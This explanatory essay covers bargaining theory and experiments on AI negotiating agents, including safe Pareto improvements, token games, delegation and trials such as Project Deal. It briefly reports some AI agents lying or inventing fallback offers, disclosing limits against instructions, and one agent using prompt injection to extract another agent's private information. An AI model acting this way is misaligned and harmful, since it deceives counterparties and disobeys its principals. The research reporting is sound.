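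The other side has to believe that the agent really has the new goal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study how to give such goals to language-model agents.

### A program that renegotiates

Software agents that can read each other's code can improve on a default without changing their goals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) explains how with an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on one of three meeting slots. If both assistants pick Slot 1, the first principal gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 gives each principal 1. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

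Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably submit a program that requests its own favourite slot but concedes to a program that never concedes. Each principal's best reply is then a program that never concedes. Both principals submit one, the assistants pick Slots 1 and 2, and the meeting doesn't happen.

A renegotiation program contains a default program and a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with Pareto improvements on them. It runs as follows:

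1. Check whether the other player's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, go to line 6.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Check whether both renegotiation functions replace that outcome with the same one.
4. If they do, play your part of the replacement.
5. If they don't, play your part of the default outcome.
6. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, play the default program.

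Suppose both functions replace any mismatch with a meeting in Slot 3, and both defaults are the programs that never budge. At line 1, each program finds that the other renegotiates. At line 2, it computes that the defaults would pick Slots 1 and 2. The functions agree on Slot 3 at line 3, so both programs play Slot 3 at line 4 and get 1 each. If both defaults had picked Slot 1, the functions would have left that outcome unchanged.

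DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the same idea to two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties can instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

Unlike the commissions' new instructions, this method doesn't assume that players avoid dominated moves. The default can be any program, including one that plays Right.

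Players may still worry that a willingness to renegotiate will count against them. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player prefers to put its default inside some renegotiation program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. Punishment means responding to the renegotiation program differently than to the default inside it when the two programs don't end up renegotiating. Without punishment, either the programs renegotiate, which leaves the player no worse off, or they don't, and the player gets what its default would have got. The result also assumes that a player who is indifferent chooses to renegotiate.

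### The worst efficient payoff

If one function replaces a mismatch with Slot 1 and the other replaces it with Slot 2, the check at line 3 of the program above fails and the assistants miss the meeting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap. Each program's set has to depend on the other program, because adding an outcome that makes a deal possible with one opponent might lead to a worse deal with another.

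Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its worst efficient payoff. This is the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. If all players renegotiate this far, each gets at least its worst efficient payoff.

In the scheduling game, the worst efficient payoff is 1 for each player, so the assistants can always fall back on Slot 3. In Chicken, it is also 1, compared with −9 in a crash. In the Row and Column game, it is 2 for each agent. If Column chooses Right as its default and demands too much, and Row refuses, the agents get at least (2, 2) instead of (−3, 2).

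Suppose the assistants are about to miss the meeting. The first adds to its set every outcome that gives the second exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3. The second does the reverse. The only outcome both add is (1, 1). Neither assistant has offered the other more than the other's worst efficient payoff, so neither should have much to gain by bargaining harder.

The result assumes each player is certain that nobody will punish it for using a program of this kind, and that if it adds these outcomes to its set, the other player will respond, if at all, only by adding some of the same outcomes. The selection rule must never make a player worse off when both sets gain outcomes that both players like at least as much as the current choice. The result also assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and accept additional outcomes when they are indifferent.

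The second belief is doubtful. Suppose the second assistant would have accepted Slot 1, for a payoff of 1, because the alternative was no meeting. If the first assistant always offers Slot 3 as a fallback, the second can refuse Slot 1 and insist on Slot 2. The second assistant still gets at least 1, but the first assistant's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, accepts that the program needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The natural fix is to offer the fallback only to players who don't bargain harder because of it. In the example, the second assistant would then lose the fallback by refusing Slot 1. It is still unknown whether the result holds for a program with this condition.

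Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee can't be much stronger. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct a case with many rounds of renegotiation, each of which makes both players better off. The players still finish barely above their worst efficient payoffs, because each expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last round and so makes only tiny concessions before then.

### Token games

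Surrogate goals require the other side to see how an agent makes decisions, which is especially hard if the decision-maker is a person or a committee. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) instead use promises that an outsider can check afterwards from what the players did.

In a token game, each player writes a symbol on a piece of paper, and they all reveal their papers at the same time. The symbols matter only because the players have already committed to particular actions in the real game for each combination of symbols.

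A later paper by the same two researchers, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrates this with a game called Chicken with Concede. The second driver has an extra move that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

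The second driver always prefers Swerve to Concede, so by default the drivers play ordinary Chicken. But Concede produces the largest total, 8, and the drivers can use it if they can also make side payments. They agree on the following plan:

| Tokens | What the drivers do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | The second concedes and the first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | The second concedes and the first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
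| Swerve, Swerve | The second concedes and the first pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, Dare | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

The token game changes every payoff v in ordinary Chicken to 0.5v + 2.5. A driver who would have won 5 still gets 5, and every other payoff rises. The two games have the same structure, so in both, daring is the better choice only if the other driver dares less than one time in six. If the drivers play both games the same way, each can accept the token game even if it is still convinced that it would have won ordinary Chicken.

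The drivers agree to crash on purpose five times in twelve after two Dare tokens because removing the crash altogether would change how attractive Dare is compared with Swerve. They could then no longer assume that they would choose their tokens as they would have chosen their moves.

The original token games had no side payments. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example from 2025, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either with its navy or by announcement. Claims to the whole seaway are dominated, because a country that makes one alone provokes international outrage. If both make one, however, and only one sends its navy, the payoffs are 8 and −1, a larger total than any default outcome offers. By randomising over such outcomes, the countries can turn each default payoff v into 0.6v + 2. For example, 5 and 0 become 5 and 2. (The paper's table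 gives −5.5 each for a double naval claim, which is worth −10 by default, but the formula gives −4.)

Ordinary Chicken has no improvement of this kind. Its three outcomes without a crash are all Pareto optimal, so their payoffs must stay the same. If a rule of the form mv + b leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, including the −9 for a crash.

If the drivers could prove what they would have done by default, they could replace the crash and leave every other outcome unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can prove this, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever some possible default outcome is not Pareto optimal. People can rarely offer such proof, but renegotiation programs can read each other's defaults.

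### Burning payoff, side payments and outside bettors

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper gives the players of token games three further abilities.

The first is to burn payoff, meaning that a player destroys some of its own. In one of their games, a possible default outcome of (6, 2) is Pareto optimal, so it cannot change. The second player's payoff of 2 lies between its best and worst, so none of its payoffs can change. The first player's payoffs can still improve from v to 0.5v + 3, so the outcome (4, 0) has to become (5, 0). No combination of moves gives (5, 0), but one gives (5, 5), and the second player can then burn 5. In two-player games, an improvement that exists only because players can burn payoff benefits just one of them.

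Side payments help more often, sometimes even in games without dominated moves. Suppose the first driver in Chicken gets 6 instead of 5 for winning, and nothing else changes. The drivers can raise the first driver's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2, so that it gets −6 instead of −9 in a crash, and leave the second driver's unchanged. Since only the first driver gains, it might want to pay the second a fee for agreeing. The fee would leave the first driver worse off if it would have won anyway, because the payoffs when it wins, 6 and 1, already add up to the largest total in the game.

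In ordinary Chicken, every outcome except a crash totals 6, and side payments alone don't help. But the drivers can sell a security to an outside bettor beforehand and split the price equally. They agree that if both reveal Dare, they will swerve and then pay the security's holder 12 each. This leaves each driver with −9, as in a crash, and gives the holder 24. For any other pair of tokens, the drivers get their usual payoffs and the holder gets nothing. Each driver therefore gains half the price of the security, whatever tokens they reveal.

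In the mixed equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six, so a bettor who expects this should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers' average total then rises from about 5.33 to 6, the most they could get. This resembles insurance in reverse, because the drivers receive a fixed sum upfront and pay out if things go badly.

An improvement of this kind exists in almost every game whose total payoff can vary, but it requires several conditions. The players must make no other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by committing to play badly. The bettor must have no influence on the play, because it profits from a clash. The money must stay in escrow until after play, so that the players can't infer from the price what the bettor expects them to do. The drivers must be able to pay 12 each after two Dare tokens, which is a real restriction for a small firm.

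If nobody is willing to bet, two separate groups of players can swap securities, and then no one needs to estimate any probabilities.

### How often an improvement exists

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The percentages of games in which they found a safe Pareto improvement were:

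| Method | Any improvement | Only one player can gain | Players want different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed deal | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| One fixed deal with side payments | 10.1% | 0% | 5.4% |
| New payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| New payoffs for representatives, with side payments | 12.1% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
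| Token game with side payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.3% |

A fixed deal counts only if it is at least as good for both players as every outcome they might reach by default. The two parliaments used the method called "new payoffs for representatives".

Most of the additional improvements behind the rise from 9.0% to 46.3% benefit only one player. The share of games in which both can gain rises only from about 8% to about 13%. A player that gains nothing can still sign without risk, but it has no reason of its own to do so.

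The results also depend on which moves the players ignore by default. If they also drop any move that a mixture of other moves always beats, the figures rise to 13.5% for plain token games and 51.6% with side payments. These figures don't estimate how often improvements exist in real negotiations, because real payoffs aren't random. For example, ordinary Chicken has several outcomes with exactly the same total payoff, which almost never happens when payoffs are random.

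### Choosing among improvements

A game can have many safe Pareto improvements, and the players have to agree on one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It is itself a bargaining problem, and its disagreement point is the original game played in the usual way.

In Chicken with Concede, for example, several token games are safe. The first driver could propose one that adds 2 to its own payoff in every outcome and leaves the second driver's payoffs unchanged. The second driver could propose the reverse, or they could add 1 to each driver's payoff.

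The drivers' beliefs about the default matter again here. A driver who expects to win 5 would rather add 1 to every payoff than use 0.5v + 2.5, which leaves the 5 unchanged. A driver who expects a crash prefers the second formula, which adds 7 to the −9. Neither proposal can hurt either driver, but they can still fail to agree and end up playing the original game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how hard this bargaining would be in the random games where the players wanted different improvements. They first looked at how much a player gains from the other's favourite improvement, as a share of the most it could gain from any. They then calculated the same share for the Nash bargaining solution:

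| Method | Under the other player's favourite | Under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| New payoffs for representatives | 46% | 82% |
| Token game | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with side payments | 9% | 62% |

Side payments make more improvements possible, but they also give the players more to argue about, because the players can shift the gains between them. The calculation treats every possible default outcome as equally likely and assumes that both players know what each improvement is worth to the other. Real players would have private beliefs about the default and reasons to misstate them.

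The result on worst efficient payoffs partly solves the selection problem, because players can reach those payoffs without first agreeing on an improvement. They would still have to bargain over anything better.

### Do softer outcomes invite harder bargaining?

Suppose the two drivers agree that if they are about to crash, they will stop and take 1 each. This agreement can leave both worse off, even though it looks like a Pareto improvement, because daring now gives a driver at least as much as swerving, whatever the other does. If both respond by daring, they get 1 each, compared with an average of 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

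This is a form of moral hazard, like insured people driving less carefully. Token games avoid it by preserving the structure of the original game, so daring is no more attractive than before. The two commissions have no reason to become more aggressive either, because they dislike a stand-off as much as a war. In a renegotiation program, however, a principal can choose a more aggressive default because it knows a clash will do less harm than before.

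A player might also refuse an improvement to protect its bargaining power. Suppose Column demands 4.75, with Right as its default, and offers Row 2.5. If refusal leads to (−3, 2), Row loses 5.5 by refusing. If renegotiation would turn that outcome into (2, 2), Row loses only 0.5, so it may well refuse. Column gets 2 either way if Row refuses, so it gains nothing from agreeing to renegotiate and may lose the deal it demanded. Renegotiation here depends heavily on the assumption that indifferent players agree to it.

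The reply is that an agent should bargain as if the improvement were not available. DiGiovanni describes two ways to make this precise:

- Participation independence: the agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had refused to take part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent's demands are the same as they would have been if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse.

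If Row's demands satisfy the first condition, Column loses nothing by agreeing to renegotiate. But an agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would refuse. An opponent that refuses then faces a higher demand, which makes a real conflict more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

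Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to check. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, the agents can check it by reading each other's code. If an agent can see only whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, it may set its demands on that basis, and this weakens the argument against bargaining harder. It is also unclear how far the results hold when one agent commits first. DiGiovanni reports that the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, but this work is unpublished.

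Surrogate goals might be easier to verify, because the other side would only have to confirm that the agent's goal has changed and that the agent makes all the decisions. If the agent gets its surrogate goal before it sets its demands, it has something to lose from a threat and no reason to demand more than before. But if its principal sets the demands first, knowing that any threat will target something the principal doesn't value, the principal can make reckless demands, and the other side has good reason not to cooperate.

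## Agents that bargain for different principals

A principal that uses a surrogate goal deliberately gives its agent payoffs that differ from its own. Some unintended difference is also usual, because an agent has only an estimate of what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

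The disagreement point should be measured in the principals' payoffs, since they bear the consequences if talks fail, but the agent acts on its estimate of those payoffs. Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle for a principal who can get £60 from a dealer if the talks fail, and the buyer values the bicycle at £100. Dividing the surplus equally gives a price of £80. If the agent thinks the dealer would pay only £40, the price drops to £70, so the principal loses £10, half the agent's error.

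Errors can also change whether there is a deal. A buyer who values the bicycle at £55 shouldn't get it, but the agent that expects £40 from the dealer would sell it to them for £47.50. An agent that expects £80 would turn away a buyer willing to pay £75, although both sides could have gained.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents misjudge their principals' preferences. Employees in six offices traded books through agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

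Principals also differ in how they brief an agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote instructions for the same model. The outcomes amplified the differences between those people.

### Agents that mind failure less

Sometimes a principal does better with an agent that doesn't share its payoffs. Thomas Schelling noted that a representative can bind a player and may also have incentives of its own. In his example, a driver who threatens to go to court over a small claim may not be believed, but a car insurer's threat is more credible because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases.

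Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analyzed a related case in 1979, in which two players divide a single good by Nash's rule and can misstate how much they dislike risk. Suppose they divide 10 units, and each player's real payoff is the square root of its share. If both players send agents whose payoffs match their own, each player gets 5. If Row instead sends an agent whose payoff is simply the number of units, Row gets 6.67 and Column gets 3.33. If Column then sends the same kind of agent, each gets 5 again. Crawford and Varian showed that claiming to be indifferent to risk is the best choice whatever the other player claims, as long as nobody can claim to enjoy risk.

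Neither principal loses in that example, because the agents still reach a deal. Both can lose if their agents overvalue failure itself. Suppose failure is really worth nothing to either principal, but each can choose an agent that values it at 6. The agents divide the surplus equally as they see it, and the principals get:

| | Column's agent values failure at 0 | Column's agent values failure at 6 |
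|---|---|---|
| Row's agent values failure at 0 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Row's agent values failure at 6 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two agents that each insist on at least 6 of the 10 units can't agree, so both principals get nothing. This is a game of Chicken between the principals. Agents that each valued failure to agree at 4 units would still settle on 5 each, but they would miss every deal worth less than 8 in total.

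Delegation can also make a threat default look like an equilibrium default. In the Row and Column game, once talks have failed, Column's principal prefers Middle to Right by 3 to 2. The principal could train an agent that gets an extra 1.1 from playing Right, which makes Right that agent's best reply to Bottom. If we compute the equilibrium defaults from the agents' payoffs, the principals' disagreement point becomes (−3, 2), and with side payments they agree on (1.5, 6.5). If we use the principals' payoffs instead, the agreement is still (4, 4). A rule that relies on equilibrium defaults therefore protects Row only if those defaults are computed from the principals' payoffs.

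Liang and Xu tested a mild form of strategic delegation, in which a principal tells its agent to be more or less patient than the principal is. In their experiment, a seller that makes a product for 30 a unit negotiates with a buyer that resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. Both agents learn from their prompts how much of each side's profit remains after a round of delay (90%, 70% or 40%).

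Exaggerating the figure usually helped sellers whose true figure was 70%, as theory suggests. Seven of the nine models did best on average when the prompt gave it as 90%. When sellers' true figure was 90%, the highest that Liang and Xu tried, all nine models did best with the true figure in the prompt. Buyers were less predictable. When their true figure was 90%, five of the nine models did better if the prompt understated their patience, possibly because less patient agents settled sooner.

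These gains depend on the other agent accepting the stated figure as fact, as it did in the experiment. A real counterpart would have reason to doubt it. Liang and Xu also changed only one side's patience at a time, so their results don't show what happens when both principals exaggerate.

### What a principal has to decide

A principal needs to give its agent a walk-away value, meaning the worst deal that the agent may accept. If the principal sets this value above what it would get without a deal, it is playing the game of Chicken in the table. If it sets no value, the agent may behave erratically. According to Liang and Xu, a 2026 study by Chen and Huang found that language models acting as suppliers bargained stably only once someone had specified their minimum profit.

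The principal also has to decide whether its agent may reveal the value of its fallback. An agent with a good fallback gains by proving it, and one with a poor fallback gains by keeping quiet. But if every agent with a good fallback reveals it, silence suggests a poor one. An agent may also reveal the value without permission. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the price of a house. Selling agents built on three of the four models often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

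Models also make false claims. In the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini invented a BATNA (its best alternative to a deal) in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge deception in business-school negotiations and reported lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that hears about a rival offer should therefore ask for evidence.

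A software agent that bargains for a principal loses almost nothing by waiting, so at an impasse it may hold out while the principal goes without parts or a salary. The principal therefore has to tell the agent how much the principal loses with each day of delay.

Finally, the agent needs to know when to consult its principal. Asking can correct a wrong estimate before it does any damage, but it takes time, and being able to ask can weaken the agent's bargaining position. An agent with no authority to go below £70 can truthfully say it can't accept £65, but this is much less convincing if the buyer knows the agent can get permission from its principal. In Project Deal, the agents never consulted anyone once trading began, though Anthropic added that it did not think people should deploy agents this way.

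### Do language models respond to their fallbacks?

Shah and colleagues varied the fallback directly. The seller's lowest acceptable price for the house was $225,000 and the buyer's highest was $235,000. Pairs of agents built on the same model negotiated in six scenarios, which made one or both sides strong or weak. A strong side had a good BATNA and little time pressure, and a weak side had the reverse. In four of these scenarios only one side's position changed. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had details of the house and its neighbourhood, were:

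| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. Only GPT-4.1-mini as a buyer fits this pattern. GPT-4.1-nano settled at the top of the range and GPT-4o-mini at the bottom, regardless of which side was strong, and o4-mini's prices moved in the opposite direction to the prediction in both roles. Shah and colleagues also ran the scenarios without the details of the house. Across the 16 comparisons between a strong and a weak side in both versions, the price moved in the predicted direction in two, in the opposite direction in three, and not at all in the other 11.

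The BATNA and time pressure always changed together, so the design can't separate their effects. This matters less because prices didn't respond to the combined change. Both should push the price in the same direction, so their effects can't have cancelled out.

A more likely problem is that the prompts gave each agent both a reservation price and a BATNA. In theory the BATNA determines the reservation price. A model that treated the stated price as its only real limit would have had little reason to consider anything else. It is also hard to generalise from four small OpenAI models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but later experiments with a wider range of models contradict this.

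Liang and Xu's agents did respond to leverage when the prompt stated it explicitly. When the buyer kept 40% of its profit after each round of delay and the seller kept 90%, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average. With the figures reversed, it got 71%. The theoretical predictions are 13% and 91%, so the agents' response was about two fifths of the predicted size. Anbarci and Feltovich found a response of similar relative size among people in the demand game, although their participants were responding to disagreement payoffs, not the cost of delay.

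I think the difference between the two experiments suggests only that an agent is more likely to use its leverage if the prompt includes the exact value of that leverage.

### Do they refuse deals that are worse than no deal?

Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba never broke this rule, while the middle tier broke it 0.6% of the time and the weakest tier 19.2%. Within the weakest tier, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three that reasons before it answers.

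Most of these errors were miscalculations. In 79% of the cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods, an amount that is hard to work out when demand is uncertain. In the remaining cases, a seller accepted less than its costs.

The task is easier when the limit is a single number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, gave 13 models a price limit and had them haggle with a simulated counterpart that followed fixed rules. Each model played 1,800 episodes, including 600 in which no price was acceptable to both sides. In those 600 episodes, twelve models made no deals and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

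GPT-4o-mini was among the twelve, even though it often accepted losses in Liang and Xu's experiment. It can apparently respect a limit stated in the prompt, but not one it has to calculate. A principal with a weak model should therefore use separate software to calculate the value of each contract, as Liang and Xu also recommend.

Zhang and colleagues' result has two weaknesses as a test of discipline. First, the simulated counterpart never goes past its own limit, so an agent can offer more than it should and still not get a deal, and GLM-5.1 breached its limit in some of these episodes. Second, an agent can pass by refusing too often. When a deal was possible, GPT-4o-mini reached one only 52% of the time, while the other models did so at least 95% of the time.

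The scenarios in *PieArena* are more realistic, because agents negotiate over several issues at once and must judge whether a whole package beats their private BATNA. But Zhu, Cui and colleagues screened 326 candidate models with a negotiation that had no acceptable deal, and admitted only those that reliably walked away. The results for the 13 models in the final group therefore can't show how common it is for models to fail to walk away.

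### Model strength when the fallbacks are equal

Zhang and colleagues gave both sides a payoff of zero if they reached no deal and ran every model on the same episodes, so differences between the models' results don't come from their fallbacks. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured an average of 69% of the available gains, GPT-5.5 61%, GPT-5.4 53% and GPT-4o-mini 19%. A simple program that conceded 30% of its remaining room with every offer captured 39%.

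Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining style, which closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal strategy. Telling it the true values closed the whole gap. An agent like this would benefit far more from learning the other side's fallback than from a good forecast of it.

Liang and Xu matched stronger models against weaker ones, and again neither side got anything if the talks failed. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, upgrading the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share of the gains from 41.9% to 52.3%. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the same upgrade raised it only from 35.2% to 37.9%. With 10 units at stake, the larger improvement is worth about 1 unit, and under the side-payment formula a principal would have to raise its disagreement payoff by 2 units to gain as much.

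However, a model that is good at finding efficient contracts doesn't necessarily win a large share of the gains. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max found efficient contracts about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Google, but it kept only 27% of the gains when selling to them. When two copies of it negotiated, the buyer got 91%, although the seller was the more patient side in half of the negotiations and the buyer in only a quarter. Language models with equal fallbacks can therefore divide the gains very unequally.

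None of these experiments shows whether a better model or a better fallback helps an agent more. Zhang and colleagues and Liang and Xu kept the fallback at zero. Shah and colleagues changed it, but always had a model negotiate with itself. In *PieArena*, the BATNAs differ between scenarios, but so do the issues and payoffs. A proper comparison would have two different models negotiate with each other and change one side's fallback while holding time pressure fixed.

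### Trading real goods

Project Deal came closer to a real market. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers and haggled in a chat channel. In one version of the market, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods sold in that version.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, a coin toss decided whether an employee's agent used Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The employees didn't notice the difference. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who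 had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the model matters, but part of the advantage may have come from having better alternatives. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against each other. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. A seller with several bidders has a better outside option than a seller with one, so a strong model can improve its fallback during the negotiation. Project Deal doesn't separate this effect from skill in haggling with a single buyer.

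Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more, and the higher asking prices explain almost all of the difference.

Project Swap tested instructions more systematically, with 201 employees. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that the ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, while switching from Haiku to Opus raised the score six times as much. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

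Clubic adds that the scores came from Claude's ranking of the books. They therefore measure how well an agent did by its own estimate of its principal's tastes. That estimate matched the person's ranking on only 61% of pairs, so readers may have benefited considerably less from a stronger model than the scores indicate.

### Getting the other agent to talk

The largest body of evidence on instructions comes from an MIT competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. Liang and Xu report that it comprised 182,812 negotiations between agents with prompts from 286 people. The scenarios included job and rental contracts. Colliander reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones.

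Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led the other agent to reveal private information. Vaccaro commented that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a person.

The harm from such a leak depends on how the victim bargains. In most of the theory, both sides know the disagreement point and still share the surplus. But many agents accept any offer above their walk-away value. If the agent selling the bicycle works this way and the buyer learns that its limit is £60, the buyer can offer £61 instead of £80. A principal can reduce the risk by keeping the limit in separate software that only approves or rejects offers, though an opponent could still narrow down the limit by making many offers.

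### Norms for negotiating agents

In October 2026, the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was seeking rules for its agents to follow. The company was asking law firms how lawyers push for their clients while respecting a fair outcome, according to two people familiar with its thinking. Anthropic declined to comment.

NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* describes what Anthropic calls "negotiating norms", rules that would apply when agents represent users with conflicting interests. The company is considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance and how far the agent should trust other AI systems. It has also looked at digitally signed documents that set out the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow.

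A signed document that proves an agent has permission to negotiate could also be a commitment device of the kind Schelling described, if the other side can read it and the principal can't easily replace it. Including the limit "no deal below £70" makes the agent's refusal of lower offers credible, whether or not failure is worth £70 to its principal. If both principals sign documents with ambitious limits, they can both end up with nothing, as in the bottom-right corner of the table above. A safer document would confirm the agent's authority but leave out the limits on what it can accept.

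An agent that follows norms of fairness may also give up part of its principal's surplus to the other side. In Project Swap this loss was small, at 0.02 points, but the participants were colleagues trading books. Colliander writes that the Project Swap researchers compared agents with human intermediaries. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client.

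### Who is bound by the deal?

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong for the basic question of whether two programs can make a contract.

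The outcome is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Clubic compares a signed mandate with the 1804 French law on representation, under which a representative can do nothing beyond what the mandate allows. But that law describes a power that one person gives to another, and an AI agent isn't a person.

Whether a principal is bound by the deals its agent accepts affects the bargaining. If a principal could cancel any deal by saying that its agent had misunderstood, it could keep looking for something better while the other side remained bound. If the principal is bound by everything its agent accepts, it bears the cost of every miscalculation and successful prompt injection, unless it can recover the loss from someone else. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article in the legal trade press, lists the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that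 provides the model and the person who wrote the prompt as parties that might be responsible, but does not settle which of them is.
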